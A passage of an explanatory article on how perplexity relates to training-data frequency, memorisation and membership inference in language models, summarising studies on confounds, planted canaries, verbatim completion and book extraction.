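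Wang and colleagues did count the wording of instructions, but they compared the counts with accuracy, not perplexity. They had GPT-4o rewrite task instructions to use n-grams that were either more or less common in the training data. On TriviaQA, OLMo 7B answered 36.4% of questions correctly with the common wording and 29.8% with the rare wording. On school mathematics, it did slightly better with the rare wording, but solved only about 3% of the problems either way. The trivia result fits the idea that familiar prompts work better, but it doesn't show whether perplexity would have identified the common wording.

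A direct test would count how often each prompt and its close variants appear in a model's training data, then compare those counts with the prompts' perplexities. The prompts would need to be similar in length, and preferably short. Even in the ideal model, a long text's frequency has so little effect on its perplexity that a real model's errors could easily hide the effect.

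## What makes perplexity low or high for reasons other than frequency?

A text that never occurred in the training data can have a lower perplexity than one that occurred a thousand times. Repetition within a text, a plain style or revision by a language model can lower perplexity regardless of how often the text occurred. An unpredictable name or missing context can raise it, and the training that turns a model into a chatbot can raise or lower it.

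### Repetition and copying from context

Suppose someone picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 and strings them together. No model can predict them, so the average surprisal is ln 50,000, or 10.8, and the perplexity is 50,000. If the same string then follows a second time, a model that recognises the repeat can copy it with almost no surprisal, and the average is cut in half. For k copies in a row, perfect copying gives

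perplexity ≈ 50,000^(1/k)

This is 224 for two copies, 8.7 for five and about 3 for ten, although the string may never have occurred anywhere else.

Real models copy in this way. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a test with 1,000 strings of random tokens, each followed by a second copy without its last token, which the model has to supply. Natural language has no such sequences, so a model that succeeds must be using a general ability to copy.

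That ability probably comes from ordinary text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, words that had already occurred several times in a passage were more likely to occur again. An article that has mentioned yaks three times will probably mention them a fourth time. Pretraining minimises surprisal, so a model trained on such text learns to raise the probability of words already in the context.

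*Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) gives a simple measure of copying, based on a list of nouns that appears twice in a text:

repeat surprisal = 100 × (average surprisal in the second list / average surprisal in the first list)

A value of 100 means the first list did not help the model at all, and a value near 0 means the model copied the list almost perfectly.

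Choruses, contracts and computer code have lower perplexity partly because they repeat themselves, so earlier lines help the model predict later ones. Repetition can also affect comparisons between prompts. Gonen and colleagues placed the task input before the prompt, so if the input was a news article, a prompt that reused its words would have had lower perplexity than one that did not.

### Plain wording and fixed formats

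In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) studied ways of pushing a model to write about a chosen topic. They measured the perplexity of the generated texts with a separate model, OLMo 2 13B. The table describes five of them.

| Generated text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 |
| Two plain statements about carrots as roots and as a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
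| A sentence about London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The nonsense has the lowest perplexity, and a short, grammatical question has the highest. Macocco and colleagues explain that the question uses "carrot" in an unusual way and is too short to give the model much context. The plain statements have low perplexity because their vocabulary and structure are simple. Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had zero correlation with another language model's ratings of fluency.

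Plain wording is partly a matter of frequency, since simple words and constructions are common, but a sentence made of them may still be absent from the training data.

Fixed formats can also give text a low perplexity, even if it never appeared in the training data. Suppose a form letter has 200 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.1 nats, which gives it a perplexity of 1.11. Changing one digit in the account number, so that its surprisal rises to 7 nats, increases the perplexity only to 1.14. The difference could be this small even if the original letter occurred a million times in the training data and the changed one never did.

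*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) demonstrates this averaging effect with Google's Gemma 3 4B. The researchers compared a string of zeros with a string of zeros ending in a one. As the strings got longer, the model still copied the first correctly but failed to copy the second correctly, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together.

### Text written or revised by language models

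In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken accounts. Van Nuenen prompted the models to improve each story while preserving its meaning, then measured perplexity with the smallest version of GPT-2.

| Version | Average perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8 | |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.4 | 17.7 | −22.6% |
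| Rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7 | −9.4% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8 | −4.5% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the rewrites from March 2026, so their lower perplexity cannot come from GPT-2 having trained on them. The rewrites also used longer words on average and scored 53% higher on a measure of vocabulary diversity, so simpler vocabulary does not explain it either. They had fewer contractions and more standard phrasing, which probably made them easier to predict.

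How much machine rewriting lowers perplexity depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the style of the stories most but lowered their perplexity least, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction for machine rewriting.

### Predictable text with no match in the training data

If low perplexity were a reliable sign of exposure, a model's most predictable output would usually occur in its training data. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy tested this with Pythia-6.9B and the Pile in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025). They chose 40 Wikipedia articles on each of four technical topics and took a random quotation of 20 to 40 tokens from each article. The model continued every quotation five times, producing 800 texts.

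The team then looked for stretches in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. Stretches of six tokens or more averaged 12 to 14 tokens, depending on the topic. To compare stretches of different lengths, they split them into overlapping windows of six tokens and searched for each window with infini-gram.

| Topic | Windows | At least one exact match | More than about 50 matches | Repeats the prompt |
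|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 38% | 14% | 32% |
| Drugs | 988 | 67% | 50% | 8% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 36% | 17% | 29% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 25% | 8% | 15% |
| All | 4,701 | 41% | 21% | 21% |

Most of these highly predictable windows had no exact match. One example is "the exchanged keys are computationally indistinguishable from", a sensible phrase in a text about cryptography. Only about a fifth of the windows were at all common, such as the one containing "Standards and Technology (NIST)". About another fifth had between one and about 50 matches, few enough for a person to read the source documents.

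The high figure for drugs probably reflects the Pile's large collection of biomedical papers. Drug names are also long and recur often, and their later tokens are easy to predict.

The team repeated the genetics test with seven sizes of Pythia. The number of predictable windows fell from 8,528 with the smallest model to 1,337 with the 6.9B model, but the share with a match stayed between 28% and 36%. The low match rate is therefore not specific to one model size.

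The 41% figure is too low because Pythia and the infini-gram index use different tokenisers, so a search can miss a string that does occur in the Pile. This is especially likely when a window begins in the middle of a word.

The choice of prompts makes the share of windows that match the Pile too high. The prompts were quotations from articles in the Pile, so any window that copies its prompt automatically matches. If all the windows that repeat their prompt were among the matches, only about a quarter of the remaining windows matched.

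The probabilities themselves were also higher than the model's original ones. The team generated text at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that favors likely tokens by changing each probability p to

p^(1/0.7) / (sum of p^(1/0.7) over all tokens)

This temperature change raises a token's probability to 0.9 from 0.82 if there is a single alternative, or from 0.70 if there are ten equally likely alternatives. Some windows therefore met the threshold only because of the change. But lowering the temperature to 0.2 produced over six times as many windows on genetics and barely changed the share with a match, so temperature probably does not explain why so many windows had no match.

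Another problem is that the team selected windows by their probability in context, while a search counts a string regardless of what comes before it. Perplexity without the context, which Wuhrmann and colleagues call standalone perplexity, is closer to what the count measures. For example, each token of "a sudden influx of fast neutrons" had a probability of at least 0.9 in context, but the phrase had a standalone perplexity above 4,000.

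The study also did not search for less predictable windows from the same texts as a comparison. Perhaps far fewer than 41% of those would have matched, in which case low perplexity could still be some evidence of exposure. But the results do show that a predictable phrase is not proof of an exact copy.

### Names, numbers and the small effect of a few copies

A string can also appear often in the training data and still have high perplexity. Suppose the training data contains 10 million five-digit order numbers, and 48213 accounts for 1,000 of them. That is ten times the average for the 100,000 possible numbers. Yet even a model that reproduced these proportions exactly would give 48213 a probability of only 1 in 10,000 after the words "order number". If each digit is one token, the number's perplexity is 6.3, compared with 10 if every number were equally likely.

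Surnames, phone numbers and passwords can also have high perplexity even when they are common in absolute terms, because each is a small share of what could follow the preceding words. Their perplexity becomes very low only if the context identifies which one comes next and the model has learned the connection.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of exposure for ordinary documents. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, replacing a small part of the data with documents of their own. Their control was a model Ai2 had already released, trained on the same data in the same order without these replacements.

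The researchers first formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how predictable they were before the experiment. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The team then calculated

gain = average log-probability per token in the new model − the same average in the control

effect of exposure = gain of the inserted document − gain of its partner

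For 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, one exposure had an average effect of 0.0221, which lowers perplexity by about 2%. The model saw some research papers more than once in training. The last column of the table shows how much the effects measured for these papers would change the perplexity of a text with a perplexity of 10.

| Copies in the training data | Effect per token | Perplexity of 10 falls to |
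|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 7.2 |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 4.8 |

The drop in perplexity is nearly proportional to the number of copies, but differences in style can easily outweigh it. In van Nuenen's study, rewriting by GPT-5.4 lowered perplexity by 23%, which is between the effects of 8 and 16 copies here. This comparison is rough because the models and texts differ.

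Training on related documents had a larger effect than training on a single copy of the document itself. Research papers that Banaei and colleagues left out of the training data still gained 0.0421 per token, probably because the new model had trained on many other papers. For a paper inserted once, nearly two thirds of the total improvement over the control would have occurred without that copy. A later section covers using reference models to correct for such effects.

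### Texts that a model has forgotten

The effect of a copy fades as training continues. Banaei and colleagues measured this at checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates, or about every 2 billion tokens. On average, 68% of the measured peak effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The effect probably fades more than these figures show, because the first checkpoint came about 500 updates after the copy on average and missed the true peak.

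This forgetting is hard to see in the final model because early and late documents ended up with about the same effect. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates had a peak effect of 0.0843 and kept 21% of it, leaving about 0.018. Documents inserted after update 20,000 had a peak effect of only 0.0217 but kept 82% of it, which also leaves about 0.018. The late documents had smaller peaks because developers reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, towards the end of this stage. The smaller peaks and higher retention happened to cancel out, and a different learning-rate schedule could give a different result.

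In *Hubble*, the final models memorised inserted texts less well if they saw them only early in training than if they saw them only late. The log-probability of passages inserted 256 times rose while the insertions continued, then declined once they stopped. So even a large count does not guarantee low perplexity if all the copies came early.

One explanation for forgetting, according to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), is that updates from later data overwrite what the model had stored. But *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that models sometimes forgot email addresses and later produced them again after training on text that shared n-grams with them. A text's perplexity can therefore change even when its count in the training data stays the same.

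### Unusual tokens and missing context

Software can accidentally split a string into tokens in a way that rarely occurred in training. Many tokenisers for English attach a space to the word after it, so that " dog" is one token. If a program splits a sentence just after the space and tokenises the two parts separately, the model receives the space and "dog" as separate tokens. The characters are the same, but the model may give the sequence a much lower probability. Banaei and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the exact token sequences they had prepared for training.

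Perplexity also depends on how the start of a text is handled. Many models are trained with a special marker at the start of each document. Without it, the first token has nothing before it, and software often leaves that token out of the average. In the four-token example from the first section, skipping the first token would raise the perplexity from 3.16 to 3.68. In real texts the first token is usually hard to predict, so skipping it tends to lower the score. But if the model was trained with a marker, omitting it may raise the surprisal of later tokens.

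Missing context generally raises perplexity. A sentence from the middle of an article may refer to "the second proposal" or to a person introduced earlier, and a model given only that sentence lacks the text that would make the reference predictable. The same problem occurs when a program splits a long document into separate windows, because the model starts each window without the preceding text.

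Context can also distort a comparison between kinds of text. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), three base models (pretrained only) assigned users' instructions a lower average probability than the answers. The instructions had no text before them, while each answer came after its instruction. Someone who compared the two averages could wrongly conclude that the wording of the instructions was rarer in the training data.

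### How chat and reinforcement training change the probabilities

Training after pretraining moves a chat model's probabilities away from the pretraining text. Instruction tuning trains the model on example answers to users' requests, and reinforcement learning rewards answers scored highly by people, another model or an automatic check.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) measured the change using 1,024 Reddit conversations, by comparing the perplexity of the comment a person wrote with that of a comment the model generated in its place.

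| Model | Human comments, base | Human comments, chat | Own comments, base | Own comments, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 16.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 | 129.9 | 23.3 | 3.8 |

The four base models give human comments similar perplexities, but the chat models' perplexities differ almost tenfold. The Qwen3 chat model's high perplexity cannot be due to such comments being rare in its pretraining data, because the base version was trained on the same data and predicts them well. Each chat model also gives its own comments much lower perplexity than human ones, so a text written by the model being tested could have low perplexity even if it was not in the training data.

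Some of the difference may come from the prompts. The base models received only the conversation, while the chat models also received instructions to continue it as a particular user. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of further training from the effect of the added instructions.

Other studies find that chat models concentrate their probability on fewer options. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of possible next tokens, calculated as the exponential of the average entropy. In Llama models, chat training typically reduced it by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Human text that opens differently from the model's preferred answer can therefore have very high surprisal in its first few words.

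This change seems to depend more on the type of training than on the amount. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how far the proportions of a model's sampled answers are from target proportions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.203 for the base version of Qwen2.5, 0.168 for a version with trillions of additional tokens of ordinary pretraining, and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

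Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the entropy of Pythia 2.8B fell steadily during this stage. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked the perplexity of solutions that models had written before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Perplexity rose during training for both correct and incorrect solutions. A correct solution's perplexity can therefore rise simply because the model has become more likely to write the solution another way.

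The effects of exposure can remain even when a model's overall probabilities change. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through Ai2's full sequence of instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average difference between inserted documents and their partners remained. They scored plain text without chat markers and compared closely matched documents, so most changes in style affected both documents in a pair. A single perplexity from a chat model can't be corrected this way because there is no matched document to compare it with.

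### Confounds and how to check for them

In the table, "too common" means that perplexity overstates how often a text occurred, and "too rare" means that it understates this.

| Cause | Usual error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition within the text | Too common | Score only the first occurrence of each repeated passage |
| Copying from a prompt or earlier text | Too common | Compare scores with and without the context, and exclude copied passages |
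| Plain wording | Too common | Compare with unseen texts of similar vocabulary and structure |
| Fixed format | Too common | Look at each token's surprisal and score the variable parts separately |
| Writing or revision by a language model | Too common | Find out how the text was produced, and compare human and machine versions separately |
| Many related texts in the training data | Too common | Compare with unseen texts from the same source |
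| Probabilities adjusted by temperature | Too common for likely tokens | Use the model's original probabilities, at a temperature of 1 |
| Names, numbers and random strings | Too rare | Report their surprisal separately from that of the surrounding words |
| Forgetting | Too rare | Compare several checkpoints, if the developer has released them |
| Unusual tokenisation | Too rare | Tokenise the whole text at once, as in training |
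| Missing context | Too rare | Give every text the same kind and amount of context |
| Missing start marker | Either | Follow the model's training format and score the same positions in every text |
| Chat or reinforcement training | Either | Use the base model, or compare closely matched texts |
| Different text lengths | Either | Compare texts with equal numbers of tokens |

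## Does low perplexity mean that a text was memorised?

Low perplexity alone does not show that a model memorised a text. A stock phrase can have very low perplexity because it appeared on thousands of pages in the training data. A code planted in the training data can also leave a clear trace in the model even though its perplexity stays fairly high. The answer also depends on the test for memorisation, and researchers use at least four.

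### Four tests of memorisation

The most common test for memorisation gives the model the opening of a training text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the result is either yes or no.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) replaces the yes or no with a probability. If p is the chance that the model produces an ending of n tokens in one attempt, then

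p = (perplexity of the ending, given the opening)^(−n)

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This test therefore measures perplexity in another form, but it requires extremely low values. For a 50-token ending, a perplexity of 1.15 gives the model about a 0.1% chance of reproducing the ending on each attempt. A perplexity of 2, which most people would consider very low, gives a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁵.

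These two tests can disagree. If every token in a 50-token ending has a probability of 0.5 and every alternative is less probable, a model that always picks the most probable token will reproduce the ending every time, but random sampling will almost never do so. Now suppose that 49 of the tokens have a probability of 0.999 and the other has 0.4, while an alternative to it has 0.6. Random sampling will produce this ending 38% of the time, but always picking the most probable token will never produce it.

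The third test uses planted strings. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes inserting artificial strings, known as canaries, into the training data. They have a fixed format and random content, such as a made-up code number. After training, researchers rank the planted string by its probability among all the strings that could have filled the same slot, and calculate

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

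A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, so its exposure is 13.3 if it ranks first and 6.6 if it ranks 100th. All the candidates share a format, so a predictable format cannot raise the score. This avoids one of the main problems with using perplexity for names and numbers. However, the test needs a natural list of alternatives, which ordinary sentences lack. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the test to models during fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, because the ranking can reveal a slight rise in a code's probability even if the model never outputs the code.

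The fourth test asks what difference the text made. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced it to filter out common knowledge. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and compare those that saw a text with those that did not. In the definition that *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates,

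counterfactual memorisation = average accuracy on the text with it in training − average accuracy without it

The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment with 400 models in which the texts with high scores were mostly unusual, such as passages in capital letters, tables and multilingual text. Training that many large models is impractical. Using the paired documents described in the previous section, Banaei and colleagues estimate a similar difference with only two models, but they average over thousands of documents, so the result gives little information about any one of them.

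### A stock phrase and a locker code

Given "Please do not hesitate to", a model might assign a probability of 0.9 to each of the next eight words, "contact us if you have any further questions". The phrase appears on a vast number of pages.

Suppose one training document contains an eight-digit locker code. At each position in the code, a model trained without that document gives every digit a probability of 0.1. The model trained with it gives the correct digit 0.3 and one wrong digit 0.4, and splits the remaining 0.3 equally among the other eight digits.

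| Test | Stock phrase | Locker code |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the ending | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Completed by always picking the most probable token | Yes | No |
| Chance of reproducing it in one attempt | 43% | About 1 in 15,000 |
| Exposure | No natural list of candidates | 18.6 out of a possible 26.6 |
| Change in log-probability per token due to the document | Almost none | 1.10 |

The phrase has the lower perplexity and passes both completion tests, but removing any one page that contains it from the training data would barely change these results. The model never completes the code correctly when it picks the most probable digits, but the code ranks 256th out of 100 million candidates only because the model trained on it. By the definition in the first section, the model has partly memorised the code, while the phrase may be part of its general knowledge of English.

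The counterfactual test can also miss memorisation. If a poem appears on a thousand websites, a model may store it word for word, but removing a single copy would make little difference because 999 others remain. To see the effect, researchers would have to remove every copy, including the near-copies.

### Repetition and recall

Repetition is one of the strongest known causes of memorisation. Carlini and colleagues tested its effect on GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters, using passages that occurred between 2 and about 900 times in the Pile. They asked the models to reproduce the last 50 tokens of each passage. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share of passages that a model completed by roughly the same amount. Models rarely completed passages that had only a few copies.

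Completion rates also rose with model size and context length. A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. The largest model completed 33% of them when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. A failed completion may therefore mean only that the prompt was too short. These percentages come from a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages, so they are much higher than the share of the whole Pile that the models had memorised.

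To find out how many of the passages were easy to predict without memorisation, the team gave them to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. The largest GPT-2 model completed about 6% of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of the 6% were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases. General skill at prediction therefore can't explain most of GPT-Neo's completions.

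Passages with many copies also differ from others in many ways. Licences and web page templates, for instance, are more formulaic. The random insertions in *Hubble* avoid this problem. Its developers inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and removed matching documents from the rest of the training data, so the counts are close to exact.

For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the table shows how well average surprisal separated the inserted texts from similar texts that the developers had left out. Each figure is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen inserted text has lower surprisal than a randomly chosen omitted one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

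| Copies inserted | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After one copy, surprisal barely separates the texts, because it varies much more between passages than a single exposure changes it. After 64 copies, it separates them almost perfectly. The book passages needed more copies than the biographies, perhaps because the biographies all follow one template and so differ less from each other.

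Repeating a text in the training data can lower its perplexity before the model can recite it word for word. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages inserted four times had significantly lower surprisal than omitted ones, but the model's ability to reproduce the next 100 tokens from the first 50 improved only from 16 copies onwards. Larger models showed both effects with fewer copies.

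The biographies also show that perplexity can be low without memorisation. Models trained on some of them also gave higher probabilities to the omitted biographies, because they had learned the template and the style. Someone who compared these models with versions trained on none of the biographies could mistake that improvement for memory of the omitted people.

What a model can recall also depends on the prompt. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model almost always picked the right personal details from a list when the prompt included the rest of the biography, but did much worse when it included only the person's name. The models could produce a person's identification number when given the full text that preceded it, but not when given the name alone.

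Varied wording can make knowledge easier to retrieve. At high counts, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies did better on the name-only questions than one trained on exact copies. This supports the earlier suggestion that paraphrases may teach a model facts even though they are less effective than exact copies at making it memorise a string.

### Frequent, predictable and rare texts

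In real training data, repetition accounts for most exact recall but not all of it. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the sequences that Pythia models could complete, using the first 32 tokens as the prompt and the next 32 as the target. They used three categories:

- Recited sequences have at least six copies in the training data. They include software licences, religious texts and web page boilerplate.
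- Reconstructed sequences follow a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a list of rising numbers. A model could complete these without having seen them.
- Recollected sequences are the rest, with few copies and no such pattern.

Recited sequences were the majority at every model size, but recollected ones grew fastest, rising from 4.49% of completed sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. The number of reconstructed sequences barely rose with size, so even small models had learned the simple patterns.

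The recollected group probably includes some passages that appeared in the training data many times with slightly different wording. Much of the group was legal and religious text, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model had learned slight variations on common passages, such as different translations. A low exact-match count therefore does not show that the model learned such a text from only a few exposures.

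Perplexity was much better at identifying memorised sequences when they had few copies in the training data. Among sequences with about six copies, those that Pythia-12B could complete had clearly different perplexities from those it could not. Among heavily repeated sequences, the two groups had almost the same perplexities. Low perplexity is therefore least informative about exact recall for the most common texts, because the model predicts nearly all of them well, including those it cannot reproduce exactly.

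Once a sequence had more than five copies, the exact number added little to the team's statistical predictions of whether a model would complete it. This seems to conflict with Carlini and colleagues' finding that completion rose steadily up to about 900 copies. The difference may arise because the predictions also used perplexity. If more copies lower perplexity, and low perplexity goes with recall, perplexity will already account for much of their effect.

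In all three categories, sequences with predictable endings were also more likely to be memorised. So were sequences with unpredictable openings, except among simple patterns. An unusual opening often leads to only one continuation, whereas a common one can lead to many. Averaging the two halves into a single perplexity hides the opposite patterns in openings and endings.

### How much can a model store?

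Completing a text is also weak evidence of memorisation if the model could have worked out the answer. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a sum, which a model can complete correctly without having seen it before. They therefore measure how much better a model predicts a text than a reference model does, where the reference model stands for general knowledge of the language:

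memorised bits = log₂ P(text, model) − log₂ P(text, reference), or 0 if this is negative

In the locker example, this gives 12.7 bits for the code when the reference model is the one trained without the code. The stock phrase would score close to zero, because any good reference model also predicts it.

Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can store by training small transformers on random token sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. The total memorised rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits, so a model with 6.9 million parameters could hold the equivalent of about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

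If the same figure holds for much larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token. A token of ordinary text with a perplexity of 10 contains 3.3 bits, so the model could store less than a thousandth of its training data word for word, even if it stored nothing else. The low perplexity that a large model assigns to most text must therefore come mainly from general patterns.

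The limit applies to the total amount a model can store, so the model can still store particular texts in full. A book of 100,000 tokens at 3 bits each contains 300,000 bits, which is about a millionth of the capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model. However, the team measured capacity directly only in models with up to 20 million parameters, so these calculations extrapolate far beyond the measured sizes.

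The researchers then trained models on web text from which they had removed duplicates. Models trained on very little data could complete every training sequence. With more data, the share they could complete fell until it almost matched the share for sequences they had never seen. So when a model completes an average text that occurs once in a large collection, it may only be generalising. In some of the smaller experiments, surprisal identified training texts very well even though the models could complete none of them, a difference discussed in the next section.

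### Completing text after its removal

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* showed that a model can also complete texts word for word, including some famous quotations, after researchers remove every exact copy from the training data and retrain the model. Word-for-word output therefore doesn't prove that the exact string was in the training data, even when the string is 50 tokens long.

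Long, distinctive output is still good evidence that the model saw some version of a text, because nearly all of these completions disappeared when the team also removed passages with short overlaps in the same experiments. Other models trained on different data could complete a larger share of the few sequences left, which is further evidence that these were mostly general patterns. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the deletion test on OLMo 2 1B with 1,000 sequences. Many of the texts that this model could complete were licences and other boilerplate, which are especially likely to have near-copies.

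Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue that completion can still be useful evidence despite these results. They think researchers should compare training texts with similar texts that the model cannot have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of its training data and 5,000 from entries dated afterwards.

| Length of ending | Training passages completed | False-positive rate from later passages |
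|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The false-positive rate was about a quarter of the apparent recall for short endings and close to zero for long ones. The 0.04% came from a single later passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

The team also used the later passages to set a minimum probability for claiming memorisation. A 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 (a perplexity of roughly 1.005), while a 50-token ending needed only about 9 in a million (a perplexity of roughly 1.26). No single perplexity can therefore work as a general threshold for memorisation, because a value that is strong evidence for a long passage may be ordinary for a short one.

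### Books in open and commercial models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection that several of the models' developers are known to have trained on. They measured the probability of each 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it, and counted passages with a probability of at least 0.1%. Most models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely, and could reproduce the Harry Potter book nearly word for word.

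Famous books probably have more copies and quotations online, which could explain these exceptions. *Hubble* offers some support for this explanation. It inserted passages from popular and little-read books into the training data equally often, and the smaller models memorised both about equally well. The larger models memorised the passages from popular books only slightly better.

In their later study, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues set a threshold for each book by comparing it with a newer book by the same author, published after Llama's training cutoff. After removing quotations from older works, they counted a passage in the older book as memorised if it was more probable than every passage in the newer one. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost nothing of *Killer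 Instinct*. All four books were in the training data, so a lack of detectable memorisation does not show that a text was absent from it.

The thresholds for these books ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, equivalent to perplexities between about 3.5 and 2.6 for a 50-token passage. Many of the memorised passages were therefore far too improbable to appear in practice. By this standard, the model had memorised over two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it could be expected to reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts.

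Evidence on commercial models is less precise because outsiders usually lack both the training data and the full probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts, not all successful, to recover books from four commercial models. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper still considers it well established that some commercial models have memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted text.

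That note also disputes a 2026 study that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from commercial and open models after fine-tuning. The study counted any run of five or more matching words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and it combined the matches from 100 generated versions of each excerpt. Cooper objects that five words can easily match by chance, that the prompts included detailed summaries which could reveal some of the wording, and that the study did not run the same test on unseen books. Cooper accepts as genuine some matching runs of hundreds of words that the study found. Cooper also led both of the studies of open models described above, so much of the detailed evidence on books comes from one group of researchers.

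## Can perplexity show that a particular text was in the training data?

Perplexity is a poor test of whether one particular text was in the training data, especially if it occurred there only once. Even with thousands of specially trained models for comparison, researchers have done only moderately better than guessing. Perplexity is more promising for testing whole collections of text, or strings that someone planted at random before training.

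The simplest membership test classifies a text as part of the training set if its perplexity is below a threshold. But the experiments with inserted texts showed that a single exposure lowers a text's surprisal by far less than surprisal varies between texts.

Suppose the average surprisals of members and non-members both follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the centres of the two curves are d apart. The AUC of surprisal as a membership score is then

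AUC = Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If d is 0.022, the effect of one exposure that Banaei and colleagues measured, and σ is 0.5, the AUC is 0.512, barely better than guessing. Texts fall below the threshold mainly because they are easy to predict. For an AUC of 0.7, σ would have to shrink to about 0.03.

### Correcting for easy texts

Most corrections try to remove the differences in difficulty between texts. The most direct one subtracts the surprisal of the same text under a reference model, which ideally never trained on it:

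score = average surprisal under the tested model − average surprisal under the reference model

A lower score suggests membership. In this invented example, the correction reverses both verdicts:

| | Form letter, not in the training data | Local news report, in the training data 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal, tested model | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Perplexity, tested model | 5.0 | 20.1 |
| Average surprisal, reference model | 1.5 | 3.3 |
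| Difference | +0.1 | −0.3 |

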